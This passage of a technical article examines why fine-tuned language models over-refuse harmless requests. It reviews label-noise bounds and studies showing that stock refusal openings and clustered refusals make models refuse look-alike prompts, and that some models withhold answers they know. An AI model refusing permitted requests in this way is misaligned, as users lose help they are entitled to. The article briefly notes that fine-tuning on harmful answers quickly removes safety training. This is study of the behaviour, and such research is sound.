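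Accidental refusals reduce the strength more when annotators disagree about whether to answer a request. In the earlier example, where 55% of annotators would answer, accidental refusals cut the recorded share of answers to 49.5%, so the strength is 0. Even with a recorded share of 52%, it would be only 0.4. Zhu and colleagues define the strength as infinite when the correct labels split exactly evenly, because neither decision is then worse than the other.

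The general definition covers any number of labels. For each label, it takes the gap in probability between the most common recorded label and that label, and divides it by the corresponding gap among the correct labels. The strength is the smallest of these ratios. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the correct label is certain and the recorded labels split 60%, 30% and 10%, so the strength is 0.3.

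Suppose those three labels are answers, refusals and "pivots" to an easier or safer topic. If the developer counts pivots as refusals, the split becomes 60% answers and 40% refusals, and the strength drops to 0.2. If the original split were 40% answers, 35% refusals and 25% pivots, the same grouping would lower the strength from 0.05 to 0. Whether the data still favours answering can therefore depend on how the developer sorts the responses.

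### The bounds on excess error

A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, with both measured against the correct labels. Suppose the relative signal strength is above some positive number $\kappa$ everywhere except on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the learner has $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, some problem of this kind has an expected excess error of at least

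$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ stands for at least a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. They also give an upper bound for a learner that ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Its expected excess error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right).$$

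Here $V$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The upper bound assumes that the family includes the best classifier for the noisy labels.

The second term in each bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows. It is 4.7 times as large at a strength of 0.2 as at 0.94, so bringing it down to the same size takes about 22 times as much data. Training at a strength of 0.94 needs $1/0.94^2$, or 1.13, times as much data as at a strength of 1, which matches the earlier estimate for 3% random noise.

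The first term does not depend on $n$, so more data of the same kind cannot remove it. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues construct an input whose recorded label is always the same while its correct label could equally well be any of the $K$ possibilities, so the recorded label gives no information about the correct one.

Two developers could have identical datasets in which every question about killing weeds has a refusal, though one wants those refusals and the other considers them mistakes. A training method that uses only the dataset treats these questions the same way for both developers, so the resulting model fails one of them whether it refuses or answers. Choosing at random is wrong half the time for each developer, which is the source of the $\varepsilon/2$ in the lower bound for two labels. More examples from the same source would only add more refusals, so the missing information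 has to come from elsewhere, such as a written policy or a set of checked responses.

The same argument applies when recorded labels are mixed but mostly wrong. More data helps the learner estimate the majority label more accurately, but that label is wrong. Where the strength is small but positive, however, the learner can eventually find the right decision with enough data. Zhu and colleagues' refined upper bound therefore leaves a permanent error only for the share of inputs where the strength is exactly zero.

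These are worst-case results for learners trained only on the noisy data. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about gardening, so the model may already distinguish killing weeds from killing people before fine-tuning begins. The bounds do not account for this, so they cannot predict how often a particular model will refuse.

They do help explain how a classifier can perform well despite many wrong labels. For the photographs with about 40% wrong labels mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones. By comparing the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, they estimated that the region of zero strength covered at most 4% of the images. Wrong labels were common overall but rarely outnumbered correct ones among similar images. Refusals, by contrast, could be rare overall but outnumber compliant answers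 within one small group of similar requests.

### An example with 600 refusals

Consider an invented dataset of 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 600 harmful requests with refusals. Some requests in each group contain violent-sounding words.

| | Violent-sounding wording | Other wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, all answered | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests, all refused | 400 | 200 | 600 |
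| Refusal share | 80% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

A learner that detects only whether the wording sounds violent would have to treat the 500 violent-sounding requests alike. It would refuse them all, because that contradicts only 100 training decisions, while answering them all would contradict 400. It would answer the other 20,100 requests, because that contradicts only 200 decisions.

The learner wrongly refuses 100 of the 20,000 ordinary requests, or 0.5%. A test of typical requests would hardly detect that, but the learner refuses every look-alike request. It also answers the 200 harmful requests that use ordinary words, a third of all the harmful ones.

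These figures assume that the learner always makes the more probable decision. If it instead samples its decisions at the rates in the data, it refuses each look-alike request with 80% probability and each of the other ordinary requests with about 1% probability. This gives about 278 wrong refusals per 20,000 ordinary requests, 198 of them for requests with no violent wording. Sampling therefore slightly reduces wrong refusals of look-alike requests but adds occasional refusals elsewhere.

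### Noise depends on what the learner can distinguish

Every label in the example follows the developer's policy, so removing label errors would leave the dataset unchanged. The problem is that the learner cannot distinguish a question about weeds from a question about murder.

The label-noise description works here only if the standard of comparison is a classifier that can read the whole request. The correct decision on the 100 look-alike requests is always to answer, but only 20% of the labels on violent-sounding requests favour answering, so the strength is 0 when the model is judged on look-alike requests. If the input is only the wording, the correct labels for all 500 requests are 80% refusals, exactly like the recorded ones. The strength is then 1, and the 100 wrong refusals are part of the error that even the best wording-only classifier would make. Applying the theory to look-alike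 requests in this way is an inference, not a result that Zhu and colleagues state.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses two overlapping classes to show that seemingly irreducible uncertainty can come from a lack of information. With only one feature, the label of a point in the overlap looks random. Adding a second feature can separate the classes completely.

A second feature in the invented dataset could be whether the violence is aimed at a person. If this feature perfectly separates the 400 harmful requests from the 100 harmless ones, the learner can use the same training set to make the right decision on all 500. Now suppose the feature is right for only 90% of each group. It marks 360 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones as aimed at a person, and the learner refuses those. The learner answers the remaining 130 requests because most of them are harmless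 (90, versus 40 harmful). It now refuses 10% of the look-alike requests instead of all of them, but it also answers 40 harmful requests.

A less accurate feature may not help. If it is right 75% of the time, the unmarked requests include 100 harmful ones and 75 harmless ones, so refusing them is still correct more often than answering, and the learner still refuses all 500. With four refusals for every answer, the feature must be right more than 80% of the time to change any decision. A model may therefore represent the difference between weeds and people to some extent and still refuse both questions.

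In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) separate each input into a noise-resistant part, which determines the correct label, and a noise-sensitive part, which contributes to errors in the recorded label. In "How do I kill weeds?", the noise-resistant part might be the word "weeds" and the noise-sensitive part the word "kill". They prove that recovering the noise-sensitive part makes the transition matrix in their causal model identifiable. In practice the learner has to discover the split, which may differ between requests. For example, a question about how to poison a river is harmful even though its target is not a person.

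Another approach assumes that similar inputs have similar error rates. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, cite evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label and so make similar mistakes on them. Their method penalises differences between the estimated transition matrices of neighbouring inputs, which helps because the matrices cannot be identified from noisy labels alone. The assumption suits clustered refusals, but the result depends on how the method measures distance. "How do I kill my weeds?" and "How do I kill my boss?" differ by one word, so if distance is based on wording, the method would estimate nearly the same error rate for both.

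### Safety examples added to Alpaca

An early experiment found the combination of effects we would expect from the invented dataset. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. They made the safety examples by taking questions that people had written to provoke harmful responses, turning them into instructions, and having GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, for four passes over each mixture.

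The table gives scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The last column is the percentage of open-ended responses that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples | Share of the training set | BoolQ | PIQA | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.16 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
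| 300 | 1.5% | 77.22 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.25 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

BoolQ scores stayed near 77% throughout, and no column shows a steady decline. The preference column is more useful for detecting refusals because it uses open-ended instructions, which the model can refuse. Software for tests like BoolQ normally just compares the probabilities of fixed answers. The model with 2,000 safety examples did slightly better on the open-ended instructions than the one with none, but the difference is within the margin of error.

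The results were very different on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Ten used words with two meanings, as in shooting a photo. Others used figures of speech such as killing time, or asked about safe targets such as weeds. The remaining 20 were about discrimination, but either the group or the discrimination was nonsensical. Exaggerated-safety responses became more common as the amount of safety data increased, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave them to more than half of the prompts.

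Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may have contained too few examples like the XSTest prompts. This is close to the clustering explanation, which also suggests why the amount of safety data matters. In the invented dataset, two-thirds of the refused requests sound violent, as do 100 of the answered ones. If the number of refusals grows from zero in that proportion, the wording-only learner starts refusing violent-sounding requests once there are more than 150 refusals, or about 0.7% of the dataset. Different subjects would reach that point at different numbers of refusals, so over-refusal should rise gradually across a varied test, and no single share of refusals is safe for every dataset.

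Another result from the same study suggests that the models relied partly on superficial features. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", instead of on the versions rewritten as instructions. These models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions did. The subject matter was the same, so the grammatical form of a request must have affected whether the models refused.

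The experiment is nevertheless a weak test of the label-noise account. The paper does not report how many of the 20,000 Alpaca requests sounded harmful, so readers cannot calculate the share of refusals among harmful-sounding requests. Fifty prompts is also a small sample, and the stock wording of the refusals may have contributed to over-refusal. The results are consistent with clustering, but also with the model having learned an overly broad rule about dangerous topics.

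### Similarity to refused requests

A more direct test is to vary how closely harmless requests resemble the refused ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the harmful requests in a training set while changing as little else as possible. A request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening one legally. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o answered. GPT-4o then rephrased each one at three levels, the third of which could drop most of the original details. The filing-cabinet request ended up as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

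The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused. The first is a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been largely undone before the experiment. For Llama 2, each refusal in the training data followed a short opening that seemed to agree to the request, a technique meant to make refusals more robust. In the mixed condition, the loss was weighted 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on ordinary examples.

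| Model | Request | Before training | Refusals only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Closest to the harmful original | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 | Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 | Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 | Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 | Closest to the harmful original | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 | Level 1 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 2 | Level 2 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
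| Llama 2 | Level 3 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

As the clustering account predicts, refusals became less common as the requests moved further from the originals. The Llama 3 results are the clearer evidence, since that model refused hardly any of the requests before training. Llama 2 already refused the closest requests more often than the distant ones, so part of its pattern existed before training. When Llama 3 trained on refusals alone, it refused almost everything, however distant from the originals, which also makes sense because the training data contained no examples of answering.

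Xue and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of requests. After training Llama 2 on refusals alone, they gave it harmless requests from Koala, a collection of general dialogue prompts. In these representations, the requests it refused were, on average, closer to the rewritten harmful requests than the ones it answered were. This is a correlation, but it holds for requests that the researchers had not designed to resemble anything harmful.

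Other results from the same study are harder to explain by resemblance. After training on refusals together with about 22,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3 refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which have little in common with instructions for burglary. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the same mixture refused 30.4% of them. Xue and colleagues suggest that models also learn to refuse when they see general phrases such as "Can you help me", but the Llama 3 result looks more like a general tendency to refuse than a cluster of errors around dangerous subjects.

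In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for differences between correct and mistaken refusals in the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on passages that ranged from innocuous to openly harmful. The model sometimes refused a legitimate task because of the passage, for example when a user asked for the sentiment of a question about killing someone.

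The model's representations of wrongly refused requests were among those of answered requests for the same task. For example, a refused translation request was close to translation requests that the model answered. Grouping requests by task gave a separation score of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, while separating refused from answered requests within a task gave at most 0.17. This is evidence against the explanation that look-alike requests are simply indistinguishable from harmful ones, in which case the representations of the two should overlap.

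Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations could also tell wrong refusals from right ones almost perfectly, even in the first layers. Maskey and colleagues warn that the classifiers may have relied on wording instead of harmfulness, because the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets and used different words. The result therefore may not show that the model had the information needed to decide correctly.

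Their findings are compatible with those of Xue and colleagues. A translation request about chlorine gas may mostly resemble other translation requests and still be slightly closer to harmful requests than most translations are. The decision to refuse could depend on that smaller difference. The theory depends on the proportion of refusals among the training examples that the model treats as similar, but neither study measures it.

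### Similar questions with opposite targets

Knowledge refusals provide another test, and here researchers did look for similar training examples with opposite targets. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that replacing the target answer with "I don't know" only where the model's own answer is wrong causes over-refusal, because the model may represent a question it can answer and one it cannot in nearly the same way. They call this a *static conflict*.

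To measure it, they took the representation $r$ of each question from the model's last hidden layer. For each question with the target "I don't know", they found the most similar question that kept its answer. The conflict rate is the proportion whose best match has a cosine similarity above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{idk}}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \in D_{\text{ans}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau\right].$$

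Here $D_{\text{idk}}$ contains the questions whose target is "I don't know", $D_{\text{ans}}$ contains the questions that kept their answers, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A cosine similarity of 1 means two representations point in the same direction. Zhu, Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 0.97 and found substantial conflict across several models and datasets.

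The conflict rate is related to relative signal strength but does not measure it. A refusal with one answered neighbour counts as a conflict whether its other neighbours are mostly answers or mostly refusals, but the theory depends on which decision is in the majority. The two targets may also both be correct, because the model can know one answer and not the other. As in the weeds and murder example, the apparent noise then comes from a representation that does not separate the cases well.

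The proposed remedy, CRaFT, adds a measure of how certain the model is. For multiple-choice questions, certainty depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few options. For open-ended questions, it depends on how similar ten sampled answers are to one another. CRaFT keeps the questions the model gets right with the highest certainty and those it gets wrong with the lowest. Dropping the rest lowered the conflict rate.

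Zhu, Ma and colleagues justify this by arguing that correctness can change abruptly between similar questions, while certainty changes smoothly. They attribute the abrupt changes to discontinuities in the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, but that function is smooth. A simpler explanation is the cut-off, since with a threshold of one half, a question scoring 0.49 for correctness gets "I don't know" and one scoring 0.51 keeps its answer.

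They also identify a *dynamic conflict*. Fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, but the targets reflect what it could answer at the start. An "I don't know" that was right before training may therefore be wrong by the end. To predict such changes, they first fine-tune a copy of the model on questions that it already answers correctly and confidently, then test it on the whole training set. CRaFT discards questions with low initial correctness if their score did not fall after this trial fine-tuning.

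On MMLU, the rehearsal raised the correctness score for 69% of the questions that started below 0.5. This includes small improvements, so the model had not necessarily learned to answer all of those questions. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions, the figure was only about 12%. Dynamic conflict therefore seems to depend heavily on the dataset or the type of question.

The effect on refusals is surprising for a method that aims to reduce over-refusal. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all test questions, with refusals as the remainder after correct and wrong answers.

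| Test | Training data | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No fine-tuning | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| MMLU | Selected by correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| MMLU | Correctness and certainty | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | Full CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |
| TriviaQA | No fine-tuning | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | Selected by correctness | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness and certainty | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
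| TriviaQA | Full CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

On TriviaQA, adding certainty made the model refuse less and give more correct answers, as expected from static conflict, though the model also made more mistakes. The same happened with Llama-2 and on Natural Questions, another open-ended test. On MMLU the change went the other way, and the model refused almost twice as often.

Full CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than selection by correctness alone in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two models and four tests. On MMLU with Llama 3, it reduced wrong answers by 12.0 points but also reduced correct ones by 10.6 points. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but random guessing among four options produces one correct answer for every three wrong ones, which would account for only about 4 points. The remaining loss suggests that the model was withholding answers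 it knew.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues still count this as an improvement because their main score penalises wrong answers. For this model on MMLU, each wrong answer cancels about two correct ones, so the score rises from 20.4 to 34.0. That trade-off may be sensible if mistakes do serious harm, but the higher score is not evidence that the method reduced over-refusal.

Refusals also made up a much larger share of the training sets than of ordinary fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the target for 80% of questions. At that ratio, refusals would outnumber answers in most groups of similar questions unless the model could separate known from unknown questions quite well. The experiment shows that changing which similar questions receive opposite targets can alter how often a model refuses, but it cannot show how much damage such conflicts do when refusals make up only a few per cent of the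 data.

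## How the wording of a refusal changes what is learned

Rewording the refusals in a training set can double the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that a model answers. Label-noise theory doesn't predict this effect if every refusal is paired with a request that should be refused. The theory treats "refuse" as one label, but a refusal in real training data is a string of perhaps a hundred tokens that usually opens with a stock phrase.

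### How a few words settle the decision

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote its own opening, and to 2.1% when it had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help.

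Starting a response with an apology has much the same effect on harmless requests. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The model refused 5.5% of them with no required opening and 89.1% when its response had to start with "I'm sorry". The classifier that counted refusals also read the supplied apology, which may have inflated the second figure.

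Wang and colleagues also tested why a response's opening words affect what follows. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training data, where "okay" often introduced worked reasoning, and retrained the model. When its responses had to start with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They did not repeat the edit with refusals, but an opening apology could also affect the rest of a response because of what usually followed apologies in training.

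### Dividing the loss

Write a refusal as an opening $o$ followed by an explanation $e$. Its loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(o, e \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\; -\log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, o).$$

In the refusals that Kim and Kim used for training, the stock statement averages 89 characters and the rationale 361. At four characters per token, that is roughly 22 and 90 tokens. The probabilities in this example are invented:

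| Part of the refusal | Tokens | Probability of each | Loss | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token ("I'm") | 1 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 5.5% |
| Rest of the statement | 21 | 0.80 | 4.7 | 6.6% |
| Rationale | 90 | 0.50 | 62.4 | 87.9% |

Although the rationale makes up most of the loss, the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. The size of the loss doesn't reliably indicate what the model learns. Cross-entropy training raises a target token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability. That factor is 0.98 for "I'm", 0.2 for each later token in the statement and 0.5 for each token in the rationale. If all the refusals open with "I'm", their updates also reinforce each other, while the rationales raise the scores of different words for different requests.

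Without a statement such as "I'm sorry", a refusal starts with its rationale, as in Kim and Kim's example "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Making "Counterfeiting" a more likely first word should hardly affect the response to a question about weeds, whereas making "I'm sorry" more likely could affect the response to almost anything. This inference from the loss suggests that a fixed opening should cause more over-refusal than a varied one.

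### Why safety training mostly changes the first tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*. They attribute it partly to the training data, since people don't naturally write responses that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Some defences rely on this pattern. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes one that protects only the first two tokens of a response and another that protects only the first five.

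Fine-tuning can also quickly undo what a model has learned about how to begin a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens. After six training steps, the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so there is less to learn from the later tokens. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. At a probability of 0.99, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is about 0.14.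 But in their measurements, the probability of later tokens rose sharply and then levelled off at around 0.5, where the factor is 1. The theorem gives a reason why later tokens might matter less, but doesn't establish that their effect is small.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that early tokens influence every later prediction, so more terms of the loss affect them. It also reports that safety training changes later positions, though less. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's measure of the difference between the safety-trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on.

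The changes from training may concentrate where the model commits to a decision, rather than at the start of the response as such. In an ordinary refusal the two coincide, because the decision comes first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) separates them by having a model write an assessment of the conversation before it gives an explicit decision. In that model, the changes were spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

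### The same requests with different refusals

Kim and Kim tested the effect of wording by keeping the requests fixed and changing the responses. They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, in which 1,922 of 2,163 responses consist of a refusal followed by an explanation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the responses into several versions. Kim and Kim then fine-tuned four base models for ten passes on each main version combined with 1,024 general examples, and tested them with greedy decoding.

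The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are harmful, while those in OKTest and this part of XSTest are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A request-specific rationale names the requested action, while a generic one uses a phrase such as "this kind of behavior is illegal" instead.

| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
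|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 3 | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Statement after the rationale | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| 15 varied statements, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Generic rationale | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
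| Request-specific rationale | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

The most common format in the original dataset, in which the statement comes first, caused the most over-refusal. Removing the statement raised compliance on XSTest by 32 points for Llama and by 24 to 28 points for Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was also large in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

Response length does not explain the gap. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the refusals averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the bare statements. Llama answered 74% of the XSTest prompts after training on these shortened refusals, compared with 48% after training on the bare statements.

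Adding the greeting "Thank you for asking!" to the rationales cut XSTest compliance from 71% to 44%, even though the greeting has nothing to do with refusing. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained this way thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Because the greeting came before every safety response, it probably served as a marker for refusals, much like the special token in *Refusal Tokens*.

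Removing the statement made the models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, harmful compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. This result depends partly on the judge. When GPT-5.1 graded the responses, rationale-only training and training on full refusals differed by at most three points on either harmful test, and neither was consistently safer. On four further safety tests, including jailbreaks, average harmful compliance was about one point lower after rationale-only training than after training on full refusals for each of the four models.

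Average capability scores differed by at most 2.3 points between the three main versions (full refusals, statements only and rationales only). Some individual scores differed much more: on GSM8K, Qwen scored 82% after training on statements and 69% after training on rationales, while Gemma scored 58% and 65%. Since Qwen did better with statements and Gemma with rationales, these differences look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the wording.

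The over-refusal figures depend on a strict definition, under which the judge counts any response with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if it goes on to answer. One such response apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips on shooting a football. Models that have learned stock apologies are likely to produce more responses like this, so these answers may account for some of the gap. Kim and Kim found good agreement between the judge and human ratings, but they only checked responses from a rationale-only model.

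Wording also changed the effect of adding more refusals. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, which raises the refusal share from 20% to 67% if the general examples stay at 1,024. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 48% to 16% when the refusals were statements only, but just from 71% to 70% when they were rationales only. The other three models lost 7 to 11 points with rationales only. Even so, the refusal share alone predicts over-refusal poorly.

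### Entropy, risky words and examples in the prompt

Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. The entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.1 when three are equally likely.

| Requests given to Llama-3.1-8B | Full refusals | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless look-alikes (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
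| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

We would expect low entropy on harmful requests from a model that has learned a stock opening. The XSTest figure is more informative because it shows that entropy was also close to zero at the start of the model's responses to most look-alike requests.

Kim and Kim tested which words in a request mattered by blanking out one token at a time and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's first output token. They inspected the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. After rationale-only training, words relevant to the meaning had the most influence in 78 of the prompts. After training on full refusals, they had the most influence in only 7, while risky words did in 48 and uninformative words in 24. The method measures what affects the model's certainty about its first token, which is not quite the same as what makes it refuse.

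In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock statement only to the roughly 51 refusals whose requests contained one chosen word, such as "kill", and left the other refusals as rationales. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts for each of five words. Llama's compliance on "shoot" prompts fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, and stayed between 88% and 90% when another word was chosen. The effect was weaker for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% with each of the other words, so only 6 points, or three prompts, are specific to "money". Xue and colleagues found that harmless parts of harmful requests can become cues for refusal, and this experiment suggests that opening refusals with a stock statement strengthens such cues.

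The wording of a refusal matters even without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim placed a few sample refusals in the prompt of the base Llama model. It answered 81% of XSTest requests when the samples were rationales and 52% when they were full refusals. Because no parameters changed, training's concentration on early tokens cannot fully explain this difference.

### What the decision labels leave unexplained

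In nearly every version of Kim and Kim's data, the same harmful requests are paired with refusals and the general requests with answers. The recorded decisions are therefore the same, and so are the transition matrix and the relative signal strength at each request. A noise model that uses only the decisions has to predict the same amount of over-refusal for each version, but over-refusal ranged from 20% to 61% of XSTest prompts for the same base model. Kim and Kim do not discuss label noise, but their results imply that noise in the decisions cannot explain this difference.

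One objection is that removing the statement of refusal sometimes changes the decision as well. In one training example, the user asks what would happen if they put a fork in the microwave for five minutes. The full refusal contains a statement declining to answer, followed by a warning about sparks, burns and fire. Without the statement, the warning nearly answers the question, so the label has arguably changed from *refuse* to *answer*.

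This objection doesn't apply to the versions that keep an explicit refusal in every response. Moving the refusal from the beginning of the response to the end raised XSTest compliance from 39% to 60%, and varying the refusal's wording raised compliance to 55%.

None of this contradicts the theorems about label noise, which are worst-case limits and do not predict a particular rate of over-refusal.

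### A noise model for whole texts

A defender of the label-noise account could reply that the labels should be texts or tokens instead of decisions. *Token Cleaning* (2025) moves toward this by treating every token in a fine-tuning response as labeled worth learning, and counting that label as noisy if the token is uninformative, for example because it belongs to a common phrase. But this defines noise by how useful a token is for training, so a stock apology may count as noise even when it is exactly what the developer wants the model to write.

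The earlier calculation for greedy decoding is a more promising start. Suppose 20% of the responses to a group of similar requests are refusals, and the most common opening for an answer appears in 10% of the answers. If all the refusals begin with "I'm", that token has a probability of 0.20 and the most common answer opening has 0.08, so greedy decoding starts a refusal. With 15 equally common refusal openings, each has a probability of about 0.013, so greedy decoding starts an answer. The calculation correctly predicts that a fixed greeting increases over-refusal, and that varying the statement or moving it to the end reduces over-refusal.

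The entropy measurements count against this explanation, though. If the answers in the example are spread evenly over ten openings, the first token has an entropy of about 2.3. Llama refused 61% of the XSTest prompts after training on full refusals. If a refusal had been the most likely opening by such a narrow margin on those prompts, the average entropy would have been at least 1.4, not 0.25. The model seems to have assigned a high probability to refusing when it refused, so the wording probably changed how likely it was to refuse overall. Sampling many responses to each prompt would test this directly, because the calculation predicts the same total refusal rate for every wording.

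A fuller noise model would need a clean text for each request and a rule for how texts become corrupted. A complete transition matrix would be far too large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. A simple rule might be that the clean text is the rationale alone and corruption adds the stock statement to the front.

Under that rule, however, all the errors fall on harmful requests, and the answers to ordinary requests are clean. The fine-tuned model would refuse a question about weeds only if it treated that question like the harmful ones. Kim and Kim's results suggest that the wording of the refusals affects how strongly it groups such questions with harmful ones. A noise model for texts would therefore also have to specify how the training responses shape the features the fine-tuned model uses to compare requests. The theorems on label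 noise do not describe this.

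## Refusals mixed into general data and refusals trained last

A transition matrix describes a dataset as a whole, so reordering the examples does not change it. Order does affect training, however, and developers schedule refusals in two ways. Some shuffle them into a large mixture of general examples. Others train the model on general or reasoning data first, then only on safety data. With 1,000 refusals and a million other examples, refusals make up 0.1% of all training examples under either schedule, but 100% of the final stage under the second.

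An invented model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows why this could matter. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$ on general examples and $\tfrac12(\theta-b)^2$ on refusals. In a mixture with refusal share $\rho$, the average loss is lowest at

$$\theta = a + \rho\,(b-a),$$

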